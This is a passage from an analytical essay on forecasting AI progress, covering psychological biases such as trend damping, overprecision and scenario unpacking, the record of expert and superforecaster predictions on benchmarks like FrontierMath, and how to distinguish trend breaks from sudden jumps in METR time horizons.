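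In another experiment, each person saw only one chart, and people still damped straight and accelerating trends. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people combine the chart with a general expectation of how fast things grow, which they learn from experience. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 experiment by Keren in which Canadians and Israelis predicted food prices from an exponentially rising series. The Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped the trend much less.

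That expectation is often reasonable. Populations, tumors and the spread of technologies tend to follow S-shaped curves, in which growth accelerates, then slows as it approaches a limit. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, found that damping trends that are unlikely to persist can make statistical forecasts more accurate. Harvey and Reimers report that damping improved longer-range forecasts across 1,001 real series, and that a later competition with 3,003 series confirmed the result.

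A forecaster who expects the current AI trend to slow may be using sound general knowledge, but this knowledge justifies lowering the median more than the 90th percentile. If four in five comparable trends slow and one in five continues or accelerates, the median should be below the trend line and the 90th percentile on or above it. Lowering the whole distribution equally would give the upper tail less probability than the historical evidence supports.

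Keren's result suggests that economists, who mostly work with slowly changing series, would damp AI trends more than AI researchers do. The economists' lower growth forecasts under rapid progress fit this prediction, but their arguments about slow diffusion could also explain those forecasts. Harvey and Reimers found damping in online volunteers, but other experiments found less. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately and with little bias. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

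### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists use the term "overprecision" for the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman summarized studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. In most of these studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside the ranges. They attributed this to anchoring, because people estimating a 90th percentile probably start from their best estimate and move up too little.

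Soll, Palley and colleagues offer another explanation in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. People know they are uncertain about where a distribution lies, but they don't know how to widen it to reflect that uncertainty. For instance, someone forecasting AI capability may allow for scatter around the current trend but not for the possibility that the trend itself is the wrong guide.

Overconfidence is the mechanism with the best evidence from working forecasters. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 predictions from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economic forecasts in the United States since 1968. Forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology*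 (2024) reports that the researchers found little evidence of optimistic bias, so rosy expectations weren't the main cause of the errors.

Whether people's forecast ranges are too narrow or too wide depends on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares forecasters' squared errors with their stated variance, using surveys from 1982 to 2022. For forecasts one to two years ahead, squared errors averaged two to four times the stated variance. If errors follow a bell curve, outcomes would exceed the stated 90th percentile about 18% to 26% of the time instead of 10%. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the stated ranges were slightly too wide. The estimates for one to two years ahead are imprecise, and those for inflation are compatible with no overconfidence.

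Experts did badly on a fast-growing process too. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, clinicians and other specialists in April 2020. The experts gave ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, but only 36% to 57% of the ranges did, depending on the question. Their median forecast for British deaths by the end of the year was 30,000, while the official count was 75,346. Members of the public did worse, with a median of 20,000. But the experts overestimated how deadly the virus would be per infection worldwide, so their errors did not all point toward a milder pandemic. The four questions also concerned a single event, so they are far from four independent tests.

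If overprecision affects AI forecasts in the same way, upper percentiles for 2030 and beyond will be too low. That conclusion extrapolates from horizons of two years or less. Overprecision may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. *Wide of the mark* (Moore, Carter and Yang, 2015) found that people's distributions for chance events with known odds were too wide, though less so after experience. Overprecision seems to be greatest when people don't know which process they are forecasting, as is usual with AI.

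### When the question reverses the error

Tversky and Kahneman also found that the same knowledge can produce thin or fat tails, depending on the question. They asked one group for the 10th or 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. Outcomes to which the group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time, so its tails were too thin.

A second group received the first group's median answers as thresholds and judged the odds that each one exceeded the true value. If the groups had agreed, those odds would have been 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. Events that they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so they overestimated the unlikely outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who judge odds start from 50-50, or from the value in the question, and adjust too little.

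Scenario surveys use both formats. Asking for the 90th percentile of growth resembles the first, and asking for the probability of rapid AI progress resembles the second. The threshold questions suggested earlier as a test of coherence could therefore introduce their own bias, leading forecasters to overstate the tail.

### Rare events in descriptions and in experience

People who learn about a rare event from their own experience often behave as if it were less likely than it is. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the probabilities, while the others pressed buttons to sample the payoffs as often as they liked before choosing.

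One choice was between a 10% chance of winning 32 points and a certain 3 points. Of those who read the probabilities, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. The difference was larger when the choice was between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. In that case, 64% of those who read the probabilities chose the rarer prize, compared with 12% of those who sampled.

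Small samples explain much of this. The students typically drew about 15 times in total, or around seven times per button. An event with a 10% probability on each draw has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Fox and Hadar reanalyzed the data in 2006 and attributed the gap mainly to such sampling error. AI forecasters also have a small sample. If a jump in capability had a 5% chance of happening each year, someone with ten years in the field would have a 60% chance of never having seen one. That person's idea of what normally happens would not include jumps, although careful study of history could correct it.

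Written descriptions have the opposite effect, leading people to overweight small probabilities. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky reported that 72% of participants preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a guaranteed 5. In 1992 they fitted a curve to the choices of 25 graduate students. On that curve, a stated probability of 1% influences a choice about as much as 5.5% should, and 10% about as much as 19% should.

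The participants knew that the probability was 1 in 1,000, so the curve measures how they used it in a decision and is little evidence of how they would have estimated it. The curve implies that a government might overreact to a published 1% chance of an extreme outcome. Hertwig and colleagues also studied choices, so both results are weaker evidence about forecasters than the experiments on unpacking and scenarios.

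### Unpacking an event and listing the options

Describing an event in more detail tends to raise its estimated probability, even if the event itself is unchanged. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death. On average, the students gave natural causes a 58% probability. Other students judged the parts separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, for a total of 73%.

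Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with abdominal pain to physicians at Stanford. One group assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. For a second group, the researchers listed by name three of the diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered. This group gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%.

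People give too little probability to possibilities that aren't listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When they removed several major causes from the diagram, the probability people gave to "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. If an AI survey leaves out a route to sudden progress, its respondents may therefore give that part of the tail too little probability.

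Unpacking an event into specific examples can raise or lower the probability people assign to it. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples can lower it, because people then think about unlikely cases. Forecasters might therefore assign less probability to a rapid-progress scenario illustrated with implausible inventions than to the same scenario without examples.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, studied a related pull toward equal probabilities. People appear to start by dividing probability evenly among the listed options, then adjust too little for what they know. Across five studies, people's answers depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

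With three scenarios, an even division gives each one a third. If k is the strength of the pull, then

stated probability = (1 − k) × considered probability + k × 1/3.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress an average probability of 14%. Their considered probability would have been about 9% if k were 0.2, and about 6% if k were 0.3. Nobody has measured k for AI scenarios, so these figures only show how much a modest pull could matter. The pull can also lower the stated probability of rapid progress. If k were 0.2, someone who considers it 60% likely would state 55%.

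Listing two fast scenarios and one slow one would shift the even division further, giving fast progress two-thirds of the probability. Since the answers must add up to 100%, the inflation moves probability from the broad or likely scenarios to the finely divided or unlikely ones.

### Imagining how it could happen

Tversky and Kahneman observed that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. A list of vivid mishaps can make an expedition seem extremely dangerous, whatever the actual risk. They added that people may grossly underestimate dangers that are hard to imagine or that never come to mind.

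In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and informed outsiders to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Canada and for Japan, and to work through scenarios that broke those futures into more specific possibilities. Working through the scenarios raised their estimates so much that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was greatest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally the better forecasters. Because they were willing to entertain each scenario, they gave too much probability to too many futures.

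Tetlock's experiments are the closest of these studies to scenario-based AI forecasting, because they involved experts, real uncertainty and detailed futures. They suggest that a narrative such as *AI 2027* could raise a reader's probability of rapid progress by more than its arguments justify, and that open-minded readers may be especially susceptible. But the experiments concerned politics, and the dramatic changes in the scenarios mostly didn't happen. In a field where change is more common, considering such scenarios might correct a bias toward the status quo.

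### How the errors combine

The experiments suggest that a described tail scenario may get too much probability and still have too little effect on the overall forecast. Describing a scenario, listing it as an option and imagining it all raise the probability forecasters give it. But forecasters also anchor and underestimate exponential growth, so the outcome they predict within the scenario is too mild. When they turn to the overall figure, they may anchor on the baseline again.

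The hypothetical forecaster from the beginning gave a 30% chance that time horizons would grow by a factor of 5, a 60% chance of a factor of 10, and a 10% chance of a factor of 100. The next table adds the errors one at a time. It assumes that k is 0.3, that the rapid outcome is halfway back to the baseline, measured in doublings, and that the overall answer is halfway between the baseline and the implied mean.

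| Stage | Probability of rapid progress | Growth factor if rapid | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered beliefs | 10% | 100 | 17.5 |
| Pull toward equal probabilities | 17% | 100 | 23.8 |
| Outcome too close to the baseline | 17% | 32 | 12.1 |
| Overall answer too close to the baseline | 17% | 32 | 11.1 |

The forecaster's probability of rapid progress is 70% too high, but the overall mean is 37% too low. With the milder outcome, rapid progress would need a probability of about 40% to bring the implied mean back to 17.5. The chance of growth above a factor of 50 has also fallen from 10% to zero, because even the rapid scenario no longer reaches it.

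The result depends on how strong each error is. For example, if the pull toward equal probabilities were strong and the other two errors weak, the overall mean would be too high. The last error also requires people to give inconsistent answers. Professional forecasters sometimes do this in surveys, giving single-number forecasts that disagree with their own probability distributions (Clements, 2025, *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*).

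Stated growth forecasts may have fallen below implied ones in LEAP's February 2026 survey because respondents made too little use of their scenario probabilities in their overall forecasts, or because those probabilities were inflated. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly dividing a panel into thirds. One group would give an overall forecast before seeing any scenarios, another would see the usual three scenarios first, and the last would first see a version that splits rapid progress in two. If splitting the scenario raised its total probability but left the overall forecast unchanged, the list would be inflating a probability that respondents then failed to use. If the overall forecast also rose, respondents would be using the inflated probability, and comparing their forecasts with those of the first group would show how much the list had changed them.

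## Does the record of AI forecasts show neglected tails?

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been too low, and scores on one mathematics benchmark rose far beyond what a typical expert thought likely. Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the economy have held up, and several well-known predictions of rapid progress were too high. Much of the evidence is about median forecasts, because few surveys asked for a 90th percentile.

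### What a calibration test can show

If forecasters are calibrated, about one outcome in ten exceeds their 90th percentile. A higher rate means they are miscalibrated, but their median could be too low or their upper tail too thin. The next table shows how often outcomes would exceed the 90th percentile under each error if the true distribution were a bell curve.

| Forecast | Outcomes above the median | Above the 90th percentile | Below the 10th percentile |
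|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Right width, but one standard deviation too low | 84% | 39% | 1% |
| Right median, but upper half of the range half as wide as it should be | 50% | 26% | 10% |

A low median can produce more extreme surprises than a thin tail. If most outcomes land above the median and almost none fall below the 10th percentile, the whole forecast was too low, and stretching the upper tail would only partly correct it.

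AI questions also share causes, since a better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and science together. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers ten questions. If the questions are independent, the chance that four or more outcomes exceed the 90th percentile is about 1.3%. If all ten rise and fall together, there is a 10% chance that every one of them does. For cases in between, the equivalent number of independent questions is roughly

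n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of questions and r is the correlation between any two results. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

Several of the forecast misses since September 2024 may reflect a single misjudgment about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these models that month. Since then, the best score on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research group Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Anyone who expected 10 points a year would have been too low on many benchmarks at once.

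### Early contests and the 2022 tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a prize contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks over the following years. Their combined forecast for June 2022 on MATH, a set of high school competition problems, was 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they forecast 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

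The other two forecasts were much closer. Video recognition was slightly above the forecast, and resistance to deliberately altered images was below it. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which would happen about 5% of the time with four independent, calibrated forecasts. But Google announced the model with the record MATH score at the very end of June, so the MATH forecast would have missed by far less if the contest had closed a week earlier. In the next round, some forecasts were again too low, even though forecasters had seen the 2022 results.

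The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
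|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Three of the four results fell beyond the superforecasters' 90th percentile, and one fell beyond the experts'. With four independent questions, calibrated forecasters would see at least one such result 34% of the time, but three or more only 0.4% of the time. The experts' record is therefore consistent with good calibration. The superforecasters' record looks bad even if the four questions count as only two independent ones, though the questions could overlap more than that, since all four tested language models and two tested mathematics.

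The same people expected too much progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also forecast that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts forecast 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A general bias toward the status quo can't explain both these errors and the ones about AI.

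Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can therefore get a good average score by staying close to these rules and still be badly wrong about AI.

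Other forecasts show the same mixture. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks. They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the results with forecasts from a survey taken around the start of that year. The median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. They were too low for computer use (60% against 72.6%) and for the hacking benchmark Cybench (62% against 82%).

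The FrontierMath forecast was accurate because of recent news. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, already above the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*). Forecasts made after the announcement were substantially higher. Some people then expected too much. In February 2025, 14 traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a year-end score of 45% or more at 74% (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*).

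### LEAP's forecasts of AI capability

In the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel similar questions about the highest score any model would achieve on FrontierMath's three original difficulty tiers. The experts' median answers were as follows:

| Forecast for | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 40.7% |
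| End of 2027 | 38.0% | 55% | 70.0% | 94% by September 2026 |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93.0% | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, reports the September score in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. The score exceeded a typical expert's 75th-percentile forecast for a date more than four years later.

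LEAP didn't ask for a 90th percentile on this question, but the three answers allow an estimate. A beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%) fitted to the middle row gives roughly a 1% chance of 94% or more by the end of 2027. An individual expert could have had a fatter tail than the curve, and almost a quarter did expect rapid gains, with a median of at least 90% for 2030. Even so, a typical expert seems to have had a low median and put little probability near the top.

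LEAP also gave its experts a low starting number, a best score of 19% from Epoch AI's own tests, whereas the earlier survey's later respondents knew OpenAI's figure of 24%. The LEAP experts answered about half a year later but gave a lower median for the end of 2025. They may have anchored on the 19%, or they may have expected Epoch AI's tests to produce lower scores than a company's own.

Forecasters could have predicted a much higher score at the time. In July 2025, a small market on Manifold (*By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*) gave about a 57% chance that AI would score at least 80% by the end of 2026. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, written before scores reached that level, Epoch AI found that models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the later rise therefore required only that models solve these problems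 more reliably.

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025.

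A reader's comment on the institute's post noted that the 33% was 5 correct answers out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get at least 5 right about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would score that high. Luck could explain part of a 33% record, but it could hardly explain 8 correct answers out of 15, the equivalent of 53%. The institute's summary gives only a median for 2026, so the miss is evidence that the median was too low but reveals little about the tail.

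In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR's May result was already close to that. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October considered that forecast on track.

The same survey asked when AI would reach 8 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the experts expected about 1.2 doublings in the eight months to the end of 2026, then about 1.2 more over the next three to four years, which is strong trend damping. On this question, the experts were more cautious than the superforecasters, who expected a milder slowdown.

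A market with a full set of thresholds did better. In February 2026, Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* had a median of just over 20 hours and a 90th percentile of about 44 hours for the longest time horizon at the usual 50% reliability. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, had given a median of 24 hours in January, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written a month later.

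In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. The market had given about a 30% chance to a higher result, so this was hardly an extreme outcome. METR had moved to new, harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is approximate.

For the last of these LEAP questions, Todd reports that most forecasters expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had shown the panel a 2024 baseline of 2%, from an early draft of a paper. The later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Forecasters who said 4% were expecting use to double, while the revised figures imply growth of about 40%. If they had seen the later baseline and still expected a doubling, they would have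 forecast about 8%, which would have been too high.

All six results exceeded the experts' median or are likely to by the end of the year: three for FrontierMath and one each for coding, time horizons and work. If the medians were calibrated and the results independent, all six would land above the median one time in 64. Counting FrontierMath once and excluding the work question, whose baseline is faulty, leaves three subjects and raises that chance to one in eight. Reasoning models affected all three, so the results are not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still.

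### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the 2025 predictions in their *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. A year of the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second.

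The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI's contribution to research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

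Progress on time horizons ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75% of the predicted pace, with a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which gives 58% to 66%.

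These grades don't show that forecasters overestimated the tail. *AI 2027* described a single fast path, and its lead author's median date was later than the scenario's, so events were more likely than not to lag behind it. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace does suggest that it was less remote than many readers assumed. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion *AI 2027* gave its leading company.

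Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, notes that none has appeared. This supports their baseline forecast but is weak evidence about whether they underweighted the tail, because someone who gave a 30% chance to an economic boom by 2030 could have made the same forecast for 2026.

For physical tasks, LEAP's experts may have been too optimistic. Their median forecast was that driverless cars would provide 7% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, with a 75th percentile of 15%. Superforecasters expected 2%. The share was an estimated 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to triple every year to reach the experts' median and roughly double every year to reach the superforecasters'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster who expects 2.2%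 in 2027 says that an accident followed by a regulatory backlash could set growth back by a year. If progress in robotics is slow, the forecasts could turn out too low for software and too high for machines that operate in the physical world.

### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Benchmark forecasts support this, but forecasts on other questions show the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September, it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four overestimated the pace of progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of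 2025.

The ledger covers the most prominent claims, which tend to be bold, while forecasting surveys usually cover benchmarks on which models still do badly. Neither is a representative sample of AI forecasts. Anyone writing a retrospective also chooses which forecasts to include after seeing the results. Todd reduces this problem by scoring five forecasts submitted in advance to LEAP, and reports that three outcomes fell within the stated ranges and two forecasts were much too slow. But the review appeared in October 2026, after months of unusually fast progress, and five forecasts are too few to measure calibration.

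Reviewing forecasts before their deadline also biases the record toward those that were too low. If a question asks for the highest score by the end of 2030, a reviewer may learn in 2026 that a forecast was too low, but cannot learn that it was too high until the period ends. Suppose a calibrated panel answers 100 such questions, and ten results will eventually exceed its 90th percentile. If five do so by 2026, a reviewer who counts only settled questions will find that all five exceeded the 90th percentile, although the panel made no error.

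The FrontierMath forecasts for 2027 and 2030 have this problem. The forecast for the end of 2025 doesn't, because its settlement date didn't depend on the score. The result fell just inside the experts' 75th percentile. A fair review would set its questions in advance, wait for each deadline and report every result, including those for slow-moving areas.

### How much did forecasters change their minds?

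The median answer LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress rose only slightly, from 20% in the summer of 2025 to 23% among AI experts in February 2026. The real rise could be larger than three points, because the first figure was an expected vote share, which may have overstated their belief in rapid progress. The two groups also differed, since the earlier one included economists and other specialists.

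LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 gives a cleaner comparison because 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Each person's probabilities give an average level on the ten-level scale. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

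Experts' central forecasts shifted more clearly than the probability they gave to extreme outcomes. The share of experts whose most likely outcome was Level 8, a technology of the century such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. In the full panels, the average probability that experts gave to Level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to 35%. Such a small rise can be reasonable, since a high benchmark score may be strong evidence about the next few years but weak evidence about whether AI will rival the Industrial Revolution. It would also occur if forecasters accepted each new result but expected progress to slow from there.

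Todd describes a similar hesitation in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread benchmark scores by treating them as linear, although at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then.

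### Software progress against the 2030 scenarios

The scenarios for 2030 already look cautious in one respect. The slow scenario requires AI to do only about half of day-long freelance software jobs. A 27-hour time horizon means AI succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person more than three working days, so on tasks like METR's, AI has passed the slow scenario's level four years early.

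The moderate scenario sets a higher standard because it requires AI to complete almost all jobs that take up to five days, or about 40 hours. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon at 50% reliability would grow from 27 to 40 hours in about two months. If the horizon at 80% reliability is about 6 hours at the end of 2026, as Todd expected, it would reach 40 hours in the autumn of 2027. Even 80% falls short of "almost all", and the trend could slow before then.

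METR's results also don't transfer directly to freelance work. Its tasks have checkable answers, while a client may give vague instructions, change the requirements or reject working code for reasons that no test covers. The scenarios also include household robots and other abilities, so fast progress in software alone doesn't rule out a slow or moderate result overall.

In the summer of 2025, experts on average expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario in 2030. Murphy and colleagues described that scenario as a plateau near the capabilities of the time, with few improvements. AI's software abilities did not plateau, so the slow scenario now depends on its other abilities. Someone who still gives it a substantial probability needs to expect AI to lag far enough behind in robotics, scientific research and other work to decide the panel's overall judgment.

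### Which faults does the record reveal?

The record provides moderate evidence that forecasters gave fast benchmark progress too low a probability. The evidence is strongest for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and for LEAP's longer-range forecasts of FrontierMath. The largest misses, on open mathematical problems, were also underestimates. Direct evidence about the rapid scenario won't be available until 2030, but recent results can already justify giving it a higher probability. For example, if those results were twice as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in any other, a forecaster who began at 14% should move to about 25%.

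A typical expert's range for FrontierMath ended too low, which is some evidence that forecasters also imagined outcomes that were too mild. But in most of the clear misses, the result was above the median forecast, and few results were far below it. That pattern fits medians that were too low better than it fits sound medians with thin upper tails.

Forecasters' expectations about the rapid scenario can be tested only if rapid progress occurs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP panelists associate rapid progress with a ten-year jump in life expectancy. That is a large change, even though economists expect growth of only about 3% a year in the same scenario.

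Results also can't show whether forecasters fully accounted for their tail scenario in their overall forecast, because different errors can produce the same number. Suppose three people each give a 5% chance that a benchmark score will pass 90%, and all think this can happen only under rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 5% chance and is certain the score would then pass 90%. The second gives rapid progress a 20% chance but thinks the score would pass 90% in only a quarter of those cases. The third also gives it 20% and is certain the score would then pass 90%, but still answers 5% overall. If the score reaches 94%, any scoring rule penalizes all three equally, even though only the third person's forecast contradicted their own beliefs.

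LEAP has begun to collect some of the missing information. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel answered many questions about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions under specific scenarios for AI progress. Benchmark questions would also need such scenarios before anyone could trace a miss on FrontierMath to one of these three causes.

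## Are sudden jumps harder to weigh than faster trends?

Sudden jumps are harder to weigh because they may come without warning, and a forecaster who dismisses the possibility can look right for a decade. A faster trend produces new evidence every few months, so a forecaster who gave it too little weight can correct the mistake within a year or two.

### Telling a trend break from a jump

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, while a jump is a sudden gain that would have taken years at the earlier rate. For a measure that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon, one equation covers both:

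doublings so far = (old rate × total time) + jump + (change in rate × time since the break).

On a logarithmic chart, a trend break makes the line steeper, while a jump raises the line without changing its slope. Soon after the event, the two look the same because a single high point fits either.

The research group AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

size of the jump = (new value − value the trend predicted) / yearly progress on the trend.

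For exponential trends, jumps are measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 27 hours, and a model released the next day reaches 864 hours, a gain of five doublings. If time horizons had been doubling every 7 months, the jump equals 35 months of progress, but if they had been doubling every 3.6 months, it equals 18. Two forecasters who disagree about the trend will disagree about how many months of progress a jump represents, even when they accept the same measurements.

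A model can look like a sudden jump on one measure and ordinary progress on another. When METR published its time horizon for Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, some commentators said the model had broken the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch AI's broader index of benchmarks (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*).

Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The company's unreleased models, however, continue the faster rise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to those models, estimated that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence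 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent break is a return to normal.

### How fast is the current trend?

Estimated doubling times for time horizons have fallen by about half. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives the figures up to 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) gives the latest.

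| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days (6.9 months) |
| 2024 | about 185 days (6.1 months) |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days (4.4 months) |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 3.6 months |

Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for expecting an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. Progress sped up that year, but there was no very large jump.

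Some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons*, on METR's revised tests for 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

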